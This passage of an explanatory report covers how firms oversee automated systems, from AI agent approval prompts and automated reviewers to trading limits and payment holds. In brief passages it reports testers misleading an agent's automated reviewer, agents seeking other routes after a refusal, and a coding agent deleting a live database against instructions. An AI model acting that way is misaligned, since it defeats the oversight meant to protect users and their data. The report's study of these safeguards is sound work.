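Some people turn approvals off just to avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

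The natural remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Under the test above, each extra request lowers the chance that the reviewer catches the next mistake.

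Yan's experiment suggests that asking for approval less often is not enough to prevent unwanted actions. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds oversaw a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Those who wrote rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but let through the most unrequested actions, about 60%, compared with roughly 40% among people asked about each action.

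The rule-writers had mostly put off the decision. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why the rule-writers approved more. Perhaps they felt their rules had already dealt with the risk.

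### Showing what an action will do

A request can look fine by itself and still complete a harmful sequence, as with the supplier's changed account number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has told it to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

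Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
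| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information helped considerably. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. That screen also took twice as long to read as the shortest, so a firm can use it for 23 decisions a day but not for 2,880.

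A good prompt would also show whether the user can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends this and points out that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission. Another route is useful if the user objected only to the method, but if the user objected to the result, the refusal has to cover the other routes too.

People may judge plans better than individual commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about quality rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. It therefore seems sensible for a person to approve a plan once, and for the agent to ask again only when it departs from the plan or reaches an irreversible step.

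### What developers now send to a person

Anthropic and OpenAI now both use software to make most approval decisions. Anthropic previewed its automated check in March 2026 and released it to all Claude Code users in July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project without a check, but the software reviews riskier actions such as shell commands. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

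OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, an area that software walls off from the rest of the computer and the internet. A separate agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewing agent instead allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three.

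A person can manage three questions in 10,000 actions, but sees only what the software passes on. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. An engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic approval for all of his own code but checks each action that affects another team.

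OpenAI advises users who get too many routine approval requests to adjust the sandbox boundary first, which is better than teaching a human or automated reviewer to keep saying yes. The adjustment has to be narrow, though. Permission to run one test command is safe enough, but permission to run anything beginning with "python" lets the agent execute almost any code. In Anthropic's data, 43% of active command-line users had created a rule roughly this broad.

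### Name checks and scam warnings

The customer reviews a payment, and the bank's task is to supply evidence before the customer confirms it. British banks introduced a payee-name check called Confirmation of Payee in 2020, and euro-area banks have had to offer a similar one since October 2025. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the recipient's bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or don't match. The check is a soft limit because the payer sees the answer and can usually go ahead regardless.

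The name check helps the payer spot a mistyped account number or a doctored invoice. If a criminal has replaced a builder's account number with their own, the name on the account probably won't match the builder's. The check is much less useful against a fake seller whose account is in the name they gave the buyer. A fraudster on the phone can also explain away a mismatch, for instance by saying that the money must go through a solicitor's account.

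Scam warnings address the false reason a fraudster has given the victim for making a payment. A bank may ask what the money is for and then warn about that kind of fraud, for example by reminding the customer that no real bank tells people to move savings to a "safe account". However, the fraudster can coach the victim on what to answer.

Evidence from web browsers shows that warnings can work and that their design matters. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites, but through 70% of the Chrome browser's warnings about a site's security certificate. A bank should expect worse results because, unlike most browser users, its customers may have a criminal on the phone telling them to continue. It can improve its chances by saving its strongest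 warning for payments that look suspicious, since customers who see the same message on every rent payment will stop reading it.

If a name check returns a mismatch to an AI agent paying on a customer's behalf, the customer may never see it. The payment software should then hold the payment until the customer has responded to the mismatch.

### Requiring human oversight by law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. In most cases the Act doesn't require approval of each action, so it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and step in when needed. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other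 biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU has postponed these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Most of the systems compared here fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. AI-based algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although separate European trading rules apply to it, including a requirement for alerts within five seconds. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk in its table of common agents. A finance agent that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

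One argument for requiring human oversight by law is that firms save money by removing reviewers, while other people bear much of the harm. A person can also notice a mistake that nobody wrote a rule for, as the Citigroup trader eventually did. And a firm that must let somebody override a system has to build a way to do it, which Knight Capital's staff badly needed.

The best-known case against such duties is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggested that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. Green argued that a reviewer's presence makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame from those who chose it to the employee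 who used it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Green was writing about government decisions such as bail and welfare, where it may take years to learn that a decision was wrong, if anyone ever does. But a trader can compare a position with an expected figure within minutes. The employee doesn't always get the blame, either. In the Citigroup case, regulators called the typing error the immediate cause but fined the bank for inadequate controls. Still, the 5% refusal rate late in Anthropic's sessions is the sort of result we would expect if Green is right.

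AI agents make the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight harder to fulfil. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly because they are meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

Green would still allow human oversight, but only where an agency has first produced evidence that the proposed form works. That is a better rule than requiring reviewers everywhere or abandoning them, and a firm can apply it without waiting for a law. The firm could occasionally add harmless imitations of dangerous requests to the approval queue, as Anthropic did, and count how many its staff refuse. If they refuse only one in twenty, the firm should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

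## Setting limits that the system cannot exceed

People decide in advance how much a system may trade, spend or change, and software then blocks anything beyond those limits within a fraction of a second. Deciding early can help because a person who approves a dangerous request at the end of a long session might have made a good decision about the same risk a week earlier, with past figures to look at and nobody waiting for an answer.

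A working limit puts a ceiling on the earlier estimate of exposure:

exposure ≈ the smaller of (rate × human response time + amount still in progress) and the limit

The ceiling holds only if the limit counts what is still in progress, and only until the limit resets.

### A limit per purchase and a limit per day

Suppose a household lets a shopping agent spend up to $50 per purchase, and a fault makes it buy the same $50 item 1,000 times a minute. Every purchase is within the limit, so the household spends $50,000 in the first minute. If the household had also set a daily cap of $500, software would have refused the eleventh purchase, less than a second after the fault began.

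| Limits on the agent | Most it can spend in the first minute | Most it can spend in a day |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per purchase | $50,000 | $72 million |
| $50 per purchase, five purchases an hour | $250 | $6,000 |
| $50 per purchase, $500 a day | $500 | $500 |
| All three | $250 | $500 |

The account would be empty long before the agent spent $72 million. The limit per purchase is still useful alongside the $500 cap because it stops the agent from spending the whole amount on one wrong item. The hourly limit gives somebody a chance to notice the fault before the agent reaches the cap.

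If the daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $500 at 11:59 and another $500 two minutes later. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period would prevent this. The household can still lose $3,500 if nobody looks at the account for a week, so it may want a monthly cap as well. The software also has to count each purchase when the agent requests it. If it counts only completed purchases, twenty requests sent at the same moment can all pass, because none of them is in the total yet. Knight Capital's position limits had a similar gap, since they left out orders that had not yet been filled.

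### The American rule for brokers

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers in the United States to set such limits. The rule covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange, including those that let customers send orders under the broker's name. Some brokers had previously given fast-trading customers this access without any checks on their orders.

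The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take trading past a preset total. This total is called a credit threshold for a customer and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to repeat earlier orders.

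For example, if a customer with a $20 million threshold has already bought $19.5 million of shares, the broker's software must reject a further $1 million order, even though that is an ordinary size for this customer. If the customer's software sends fifty identical small orders in a second, the total may be well below the threshold, so the check for duplicates has to catch them.

The rule contains no dollar amounts. SEC staff said in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment". A broker should be ready to show why it chose a figure, how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure and how it checks that the figure is still appropriate. The staff also said that a broker using separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them. Otherwise, a customer with a $10 million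 limit at each of four exchanges in effect has a $40 million limit.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits. It can use software from an exchange or another independent supplier, but only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. If customers could raise their own limits at will, the limits would not constrain them.

Each year the broker must review the controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, says on its *Market Access Rule* page that periodic testing of the controls forms the basis for this certificate. The certificate gives a senior person a reason to ask awkward questions, but its value depends on the quality of the answers. In its 2012 certificate, Knight stated that it had processes for complying, but not that its controls actually complied, and the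 SEC later treated this as a violation in itself.

### The European list of limits

European law names the individual controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Its Article 15 requires the following:

| Control | What it blocks | A fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
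| Price collar | Orders priced outside a set range | An offer of £100 for a £10 share |
| Maximum value | Orders worth too much money | A trader types £50 million instead of £5 million |
| Maximum volume | Orders for too many shares | A trader types an amount of money into the box for shares |
| Maximum messages | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | A program places and cancels the same order thousands of times |
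| Repeated-execution throttle | Further runs of a strategy after a set number | A program gets stuck in a loop |

Limits on an order's value and on its volume each catch orders that the other misses. Suppose a firm allows up to £1 million and 50,000 shares per order. An order for 10,000 shares at £500 each is within the volume limit, but it is worth £5 million. An order to sell five million shares at 2p each is worth only £100,000, but that may be far more shares than anyone wants to buy. The volume limit also works when a price feed is down, as Citigroup's was.

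The throttle stops a firm's exposure from growing while the firm waits for a person to respond. Once a strategy has run the permitted number of times, the trading system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If that person is away, the firm loses some trading.

Firms must count every order toward these limits as soon as they send it, which closes the gap in the shopping example. They must also limit exposure, where appropriate, for each client, trader, desk and financial instrument, as well as for the whole firm. Article 8 of the same regulation, a European Commission text in the FCA's handbook, also requires firms to set limits before they deploy an algorithm. These limits cover how many instruments the algorithm trades, how many exchanges it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it builds up.

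### Who may change a hard limit

A limit gives little more protection than a warning if a busy trader can lift it. After a mistaken Citigroup order caused Nordic share prices to crash in May 2022, the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), looked at how firms apply these controls. It found that most firms had the controls but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

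ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) advises supervisors that firms must have hard limits, and it strongly recommends soft limits too. A block that the trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard limit. Traders should not be able to get around a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, or override it with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. The risk management and compliance departments should take part in any change to the limit.

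Soft limits should be lower, so that they warn the trader before an order reaches the hard limit. ESMA recommends that traders have to make some effort to override a soft limit, such as retyping the order details. This is more promising than Citigroup's list of 711 warnings, because a trader who has to retype an amount may notice that it is wrong. Monitoring staff should also see the warnings, and check for unusual trading when there are several in a row.

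RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked. The exception must be temporary, for one specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department must verify it, and a designated person must authorise it. This procedure suits a pension fund's unusually large but genuine order, which can wait half an hour, though it is rightly of no use for an algorithm that generates thousands of orders above the limit.

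ESMA's briefing isn't binding, and it doesn't apply in Britain, which kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU and has barely changed it since. In the FCA's handbook as of June 2026, Article 15 still dated from 1 January 2021, and the only amended article in that chapter was the one on firms' annual self-assessments. In its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published in March, the FCA promised to keep monitoring firms' use of algorithms and to review its wholesale conduct rules for changes that might support growth. The law firm CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* summarises many other reforms, none of them to these limits.

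### The original order and its slices

ESMA says that when a firm splits a large parent order into child orders, limits on the child orders alone aren't enough. Suppose a firm allows child orders of up to £200,000, and a trader who means to sell £1 million of shares types £100 million. The algorithm splits this into a thousand child orders of £100,000, all within the limit. A limit on the parent order would have stopped the mistake before the first sale.

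A limit on the parent order doesn't help if the algorithm slices it wrongly. Suppose a trader correctly enters £1 million, but the algorithm fails to register completed sales and keeps sending slices. The parent order and each slice are still within their limits. To catch the error, the firm has to add up the slices and compare the total with the parent order. ESMA expects firms to make this check, which Knight didn't have.

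There can be another level above the parent order, such as Citigroup's basket, which had no hard limit on its total value. A firm therefore needs a limit at every level where a mistake can enter, starting with what the trader types.

ESMA also asks firms to consider AI when setting these figures. Some firms use machine learning to produce trading signals, which ordinary algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. The limits should take into account the full range of signals the AI might produce. A hard limit works well here because software can check an order's size without any information about how the AI produced the signal behind it.

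### How well the trading limits work

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is the best recent evidence on British firms. It covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and most adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on an internal server so that orders that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well.

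The result is only partly reassuring, because the FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, a data request and meetings, and did not report testing the controls with a bad order. Citigroup also had hard limits, but they still let enough through to move share prices across Europe. After the review, the FCA required formal assurances of improvement from only two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

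### Caps on instant payments

Payment systems have caps too, but the system-wide ones are far too high to protect an ordinary customer. Britain's Faster Payments system carries up to £1 million per payment, and the two American instant payment systems raised their caps to $10 million in 2025. Banks usually set lower limits for each customer.

The euro area's instant payment scheme dropped its €100,000 cap in October 2025, and banks must now let customers set their own maximum, either per payment or per day. A daily limit protects much better against a thief who has got into the account. A limit of £10,000 per payment would not have blocked any of the £5,000 payments that the earlier fraudster sent every 20 seconds. With a daily limit of £20,000, the bank would have refused the fifth payment, and the company would have lost £20,000 instead of £230,000, even if the finance manager had never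 seen the alert.

European customers can change their limit at any time before making a payment. This helps someone buying a car, but it also means a fraudster on the phone can talk a customer through raising the limit. Singapore's large banks have offered a stricter option since late 2023. Customers can lock part of their savings against online transfers, and at some banks they can unlock it only in person at a branch or cash machine. A fraudster can still persuade a customer to make the trip, but that is harder, and a thief with only the customer's password cannot unlock the money.

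### Spending mandates for shopping agents

When an AI agent makes a purchase, the merchant and the bank cannot easily tell what its user allowed. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this problem. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorised. The signature reveals any later change to the record.

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it to confirm the goods and price. The user then looks at the final basket on a phone or computer and signs it with a key stored on that device. If the merchant adds a delivery charge afterwards, the user's signature no longer matches the basket and they have to sign again.

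Users who won't be present sign an intent mandate in advance. It might contain an instruction to buy two concert tickets for no more than $200 as soon as they go on sale, and it has an expiry date. The merchant can check the signature, the expiry date and whether its goods fit the instruction. If the merchant is unsure, it can require the user to come back and confirm. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the user's bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

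OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month, at first for purchases inside ChatGPT. It uses a restricted payment token rather than a signed mandate. When the user confirms a purchase, a payment company issues a token that stands in for the card and works only for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. If a florist receives a token for $84 and tries to charge $90, the payment fails. The florist can't charge the card another way because it never has the card number.

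Visa and Mastercard also replace the card number with a token tied to the agent.

| System | What the user approves | What the merchant or payment company checks | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | The final basket, by signing it | Whether the signatures match the basket | The user must sign again |
| AP2, user absent | Conditions, by signing them in advance | Signature, expiry date and fit with the conditions | The merchant can ask the user to confirm |
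| OpenAI and Stripe | The purchase, inside the chat | The token's merchant, amount and expiry time | The payment fails |
| Visa | Spending instructions, usually confirmed with a fingerprint or face | Whether the payment fits the instructions | Visa or the bank can refuse |
| Mastercard | A registered agent and what it may buy | The agent's token and a record of the user's instructions | The bank can refuse |

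Visa has another protocol in which the agent signs its messages to the merchant's website, so that the merchant can tell an approved agent from an unknown program. The signature identifies the agent but provides little information about how much it may spend.

A token for one merchant and one amount is the strongest of these limits, because the payment company only has to compare two numbers and a date. An advance mandate is more useful to a busy person but harder to enforce. In Google's first published code, the intent mandate had separate fields for permitted merchants, products and the expiry date, but none for a maximum price, which went into a description in ordinary words. Google said it would add fields for purchases made without the user present. If a limit isn't a number that software can check, a person or a model has to interpret it and may get it wrong.

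Advance mandates have the same problem as the order and its slices. A signature proves that the user authorised one pair of tickets for $200, but each merchant sees only its own sale. If a faulty agent shows the same mandate to five ticket sellers at once, all five could find it valid. Only someone who sees every payment, such as the bank or the company that holds the user's card details, can count how often the agent has used the mandate. The signed record may help settle who bears the loss, but it doesn't prevent the four extra purchases.

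### Permissions, isolation and budgets for AI agents

Limits on an AI agent belong in the software around the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish the harness from the scaffold, which gives the model access to particular tools. Both are good places for a limit, because the model cannot use a tool it doesn't have.

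The simplest limit is a narrow set of permissions. An agent that drafts replies to customers needs to read the mailbox and save drafts, but not to send or delete anything. The mail service can enforce this by giving the agent a password or key that works only for reading and drafting. An instruction in the prompt is much weaker. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted an investor's live database after the investor had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating users' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on a test database could not damage a live one.

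An isolated agent works on copies, or on a computer cut off from the rest of the network, so the worst it can do is ruin the copies. Isolation weakens as the agent becomes more useful, because its work eventually has to reach the real files and many tasks need the internet. A firm can limit the agent to a short list of websites and have a person or a test check its results before they replace the real files.

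Budgets and rate limits cover what remains, but a budget can easily limit the wrong thing. Many AI services let a customer cap what an agent spends on running the model. This prevents a large bill but hardly limits the damage, because a command to delete a company's customer records costs a fraction of a cent to write.

In the earlier example of the shared drive, the limit should count files deleted rather than tool calls. A limit of ten tool calls an hour would have prevented most of the folder deletions, but if the agent had started with the archive, it could have deleted all 50,000 files with its first call. A limit of 1,000 files an hour would have stopped it after five folders of 200 files and prevented it from deleting the archive at all. The storage system would have to count the files before deleting them, which it can do easily but the agent's harness can't.

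Some agents can start other agents. Ten agents with $500 each can spend $5,000, so the budget has to apply to the whole group, just as a trading limit has to apply to the parent order. This gets difficult when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared platforms and the open internet, where no organisation can control the whole. A firm that caps what its own agent pays to a supplier's agent still can't control what the supplier's agent does with the information it received.

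### Choosing the number

A sensible limit lies between the largest amount the system legitimately needs and the largest loss the company can bear. If a company's payment agent has never needed more than $38,000 in a day, and the company could survive losing $60,000, a daily cap of $45,000 leaves room for a busy day. If the company also pays $400,000 in tax once a quarter, a person can make that payment separately. The company shouldn't raise the cap to cover it, because the agent would then have the higher limit every other day too.

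Setting limits low can also cause problems. A trader who buys shares and hits a limit before selling the futures meant to offset them is left with more risk than before. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through updating a database may leave some records in the new format and the rest in the old one. Limits should therefore allow orders that reduce risk, and an agent should check that it has enough budget for the whole job before it starts.

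ESMA expects firms to base limits on data and to record how often each one blocks an order. If a limit blocks ten genuine orders a day, people will press to have it raised. A limit that has blocked nothing in three years could be well chosen or far too high, and the firm can only tell which by comparing it with normal activity.

### How limits fail

Large firms sometimes set limits that are far too high to be useful. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle an SEC case over ineffective trading controls. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it had allowed orders of up to five million shares, roughly three months of the whole market's trading in that stock. Checking only whether the firm had a limit on order size would not have revealed this problem. The SEC linked the weak controls to at least 15 market disruptions in under two years.

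Limits can also become too high over time. Suppose share prices swing wildly for a week, genuine orders start to hit a firm's limits, and the risk manager doubles the limits within minutes so that clients can trade. The following month, nobody asks to lower them, because loose limits don't get in anyone's way. The simplest remedy is to give every increase an expiry date, so that the limit returns to its previous level unless someone decides to keep the increase.

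The limit on British contactless card payments rose in a similar way, from £30 to £45 in April 2020, when shops wanted customers to touch fewer keypads, and to £100 in October 2021. In 2026 the FCA began to let each firm set its own limit. The increases may well have been right, since people like paying this way and banks ask for a PIN after several payments in a row. But the limit did not come back down after the pandemic ended.

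Limits that adjust automatically can loosen when an algorithm malfunctions. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust some limits to market conditions, and ESMA considers it good practice to update them during the day where feasible. Suppose a firm caps an algorithm at 5% of the shares traded in the past ten minutes. If the algorithm malfunctions and trades heavily, its own trades add to that total and raise the cap. Adding a fixed maximum or excluding the firm's own trades from the calculation would contain this effect.

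Money is also a poor measure of some harms. An agent with a $500 budget can email a client list to the wrong person, cancel a hospital appointment or publish a password without spending anything. Limits on the number of emails or deletions help when each action adds to the harm, but they don't help with a leaked password, because one message is enough to expose it. The only useful limit for that kind of harm is to never give the agent access to the password.

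## Slowing actions down on purpose

Limits cap how much a faulty system can do before somebody stops it. A delay gives that person more time to cancel an action before it takes effect. Gmail, for example, can hold each outgoing email for up to 30 seconds while the sender has the option to click "Undo".

In the earlier example of the hacked company account, a fraudster sent £15,000 a minute, and the company and its bank took 15 minutes to freeze the account. Suppose the bank had held every payment for ten minutes and could cancel all the held payments at once. Only the payments from the first five minutes would have gone through, so the company would have lost £75,000 instead of £225,000. With a 20-minute hold, it would have lost nothing.

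exposure ≈ rate × (human response time − delay), or zero if the delay is longer

A delay helps only if it doesn't also slow the response. If a bank sends its text alert only when the money leaves, a ten-minute hold makes the alert ten minutes late and achieves nothing, so the bank has to send the alert when the hold begins. Even then, a short hold won't help a customer who checks messages once a day.

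Delaying payments mostly holds up honest customers. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, and 100 of them are frauds averaging £2,000. If it holds every transfer for an hour and one victim in five uses the hour to cancel, it prevents £40,000 of fraud a day, or 4p for each transfer held. If it holds only the 10,000 transfers that software rates most suspicious, and these include 60 of the frauds, it prevents £24,000, or £2.40 for each transfer held. The bank gets 60% of the benefit with 1% of the waiting, although 9,940 of the 10,000 held transfers are honest. Its staff could also phone some of those 10,000 customers, which they could not do for a million.

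### Ten seconds in the euro area, four business days in Britain

European law leaves almost no time to delay an instant payment on purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the payer's bank to check the payment and send it on immediately. If the recipient's bank doesn't confirm within ten seconds that the money has arrived, the payer's bank must restore the payer's account at once. Euro-area banks have had to receive instant payments since 9 January 2025 and send them since 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries outside the euro must start receiving them by 9 January 2027 and sending them by 9 July 2027.

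Ten seconds is too short for a phone call, so a bank that suspects a scam must either send the payment or refuse it. The regulation's preamble describes the same problem with sanctions. Banks used to compare the names on each payment with lists of people whose assets the EU has frozen. Most of the matches were false, but nobody could check them in time, so banks rejected the payments.

Under the new rules, banks must check their own customers against sanctions lists at least once a day and must not repeat the check during an instant payment, so it uses none of the ten seconds allowed for the payment. This works because a customer's sanctions status rarely changes within a day. Banks can't screen for scams in advance the same way, because scams depend on why a particular customer is making a particular payment.

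HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) came into force on 30 October 2024 and let the payer's bank delay a payment when it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The power covers sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer has authorised. The bank must have its grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It can use the delay only to contact the payer or others and decide whether to make the payment.

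The regulations limit this hold to the end of the fourth business day after the order arrives. A bank may be able to hold a payment ordered on a Thursday until the end of the following Wednesday. People often call this a 72-hour hold, a figure that comes from the Treasury's explanatory memorandum, which Better Regulation reproduces. The 72 hours are the time added to the normal legal deadline, the end of the next business day.

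The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what the customer needs to do, unless that would be unlawful. It must also cover any charges or interest the customer has to pay because of the delay, even if the payment turns out to be a scam. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending a Faster Payment (FCA, *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*), which gives them another reason to check payments carefully.

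The two laws conflict less than they appear to, because the European regulation also lets a payer and a bank schedule an instant payment for a specific time, and the ten seconds start then. A bank could therefore probably offer worried customers a one-hour wait on large payments. But it could not impose the wait on a customer who wants to pay immediately, as someone being deceived by a fraudster on the phone probably would.

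### India's one-hour proposal

India came close to delaying most large transfers by default. In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* proposed a one-hour wait on transfers of ₹10,000 (a little over $100) or more to people and small businesses. During that hour, the payer's bank would set the money aside and the payer could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would explain its concern and ask the payer to confirm again. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt.

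The central bank chose its ₹10,000 threshold well, at least for targeting fraud. Transactions above it made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money involved. Indians reported about 2.8 million digital payment frauds in 2025, worth ₹229 billion. If the same shares held that year, the average fraud was about ₹179,000 above the threshold and about ₹2,200 below it. But the paper didn't give the share of honest transfers above ₹10,000, so readers can't work out how many people would wait for each fraud stopped.

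Payers could also skip the wait by approving a payee or a single payment in advance. Someone paying a hospital needs this option, but the central bank acknowledged that fraudsters could talk victims into using it.

An hour's delay may also be too short to stop some of the worst scams. In a "digital arrest", criminals pose as police officers and keep the victim on a video call, sometimes for days. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) reports over 21,900 complaints about this scam between January and August, involving more than ₹6.47 billion, or about ₹295,000 per complaint. A victim who has already been on the call for a day is unlikely to break free within another hour without outside help.

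In November the central bank dropped the compulsory one-hour delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Its new draft would instead let any customer name a trusted adult who must approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If the trusted person doesn't approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer. This uses the hour better than a compulsory delay does, because the trusted person probably isn't on the phone to the fraudster.

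The scheme is voluntary, though, and it excludes transfers through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which carries most of India's digital payments by number of transactions. The proposed start date is 1 July 2027, and comments are open until 14 December 2026 (MK, 2026, *RBI draft*).

### Holds in Singapore and Brazil

Singapore's major banks adopted a stricter rule on 15 October 2025. According to OCBC's *Safety and Security*, the rule applies when more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves an account within 24 hours. The bank then rejects the payment or holds it for 24 hours, and customers can't opt out. The Association of Banks in Singapore warned customers in *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) that legitimate payments might be delayed too.

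Customers can easily predict when the rule will apply, but it is a crude test for fraud. Someone with S$60,000 who pays a S$35,000 deposit on a flat will probably have to wait. A scammer who empties an account holding S$49,000 won't trigger the rule. The Association of Banks in Singapore explains that banks apply it to each account separately, so it doesn't cover S$90,000 split equally between two accounts. It also applies when customers move savings to their own account at another bank, because their bank can't tell who owns the other account. Fintech News Singapore reports that regular standing instructions and bills from recognised organisations are exempt.

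Some scam victims need a delay much longer than a day. Singapore's police can restrict the account of someone they believe is caught up in a scam, while leaving enough money for daily expenses. The first restriction can last up to 30 days and be extended up to five times, according to an article from Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2025). That may give relatives enough time to convince a victim who has ignored every warning.

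In Brazil, the recipient's bank can hold the money instead. Since November 2021, it has been able to block a suspicious transfer to an individual's account for up to 72 hours after the money arrives through Pix, the country's instant payment system. During that time, a fraudster can't move the money to another account. India's central bank proposed something similar in September 2026. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) describes immediate holds on amounts linked to fraud. The account holder would then have 20 days to explain those amounts.

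| Place | What starts the wait | How long it lasts | Can the payer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The payer's bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to the end of the fourth business day | Only by satisfying the bank |
| India, April proposal (since dropped) | A transfer of ₹10,000 or more | One hour | Yes, by approving the payee or payment in advance |
| India, November draft | A transfer above an amount the customer chose | Up to one hour, then the bank cancels it | Yes, by not joining |
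| Singapore | More than half of a large balance leaves in a day | 24 hours, unless the bank rejects the payment | No |
| Brazil | The recipient's bank suspects fraud | Up to 72 hours | No |

### Delays on changing the safeguards

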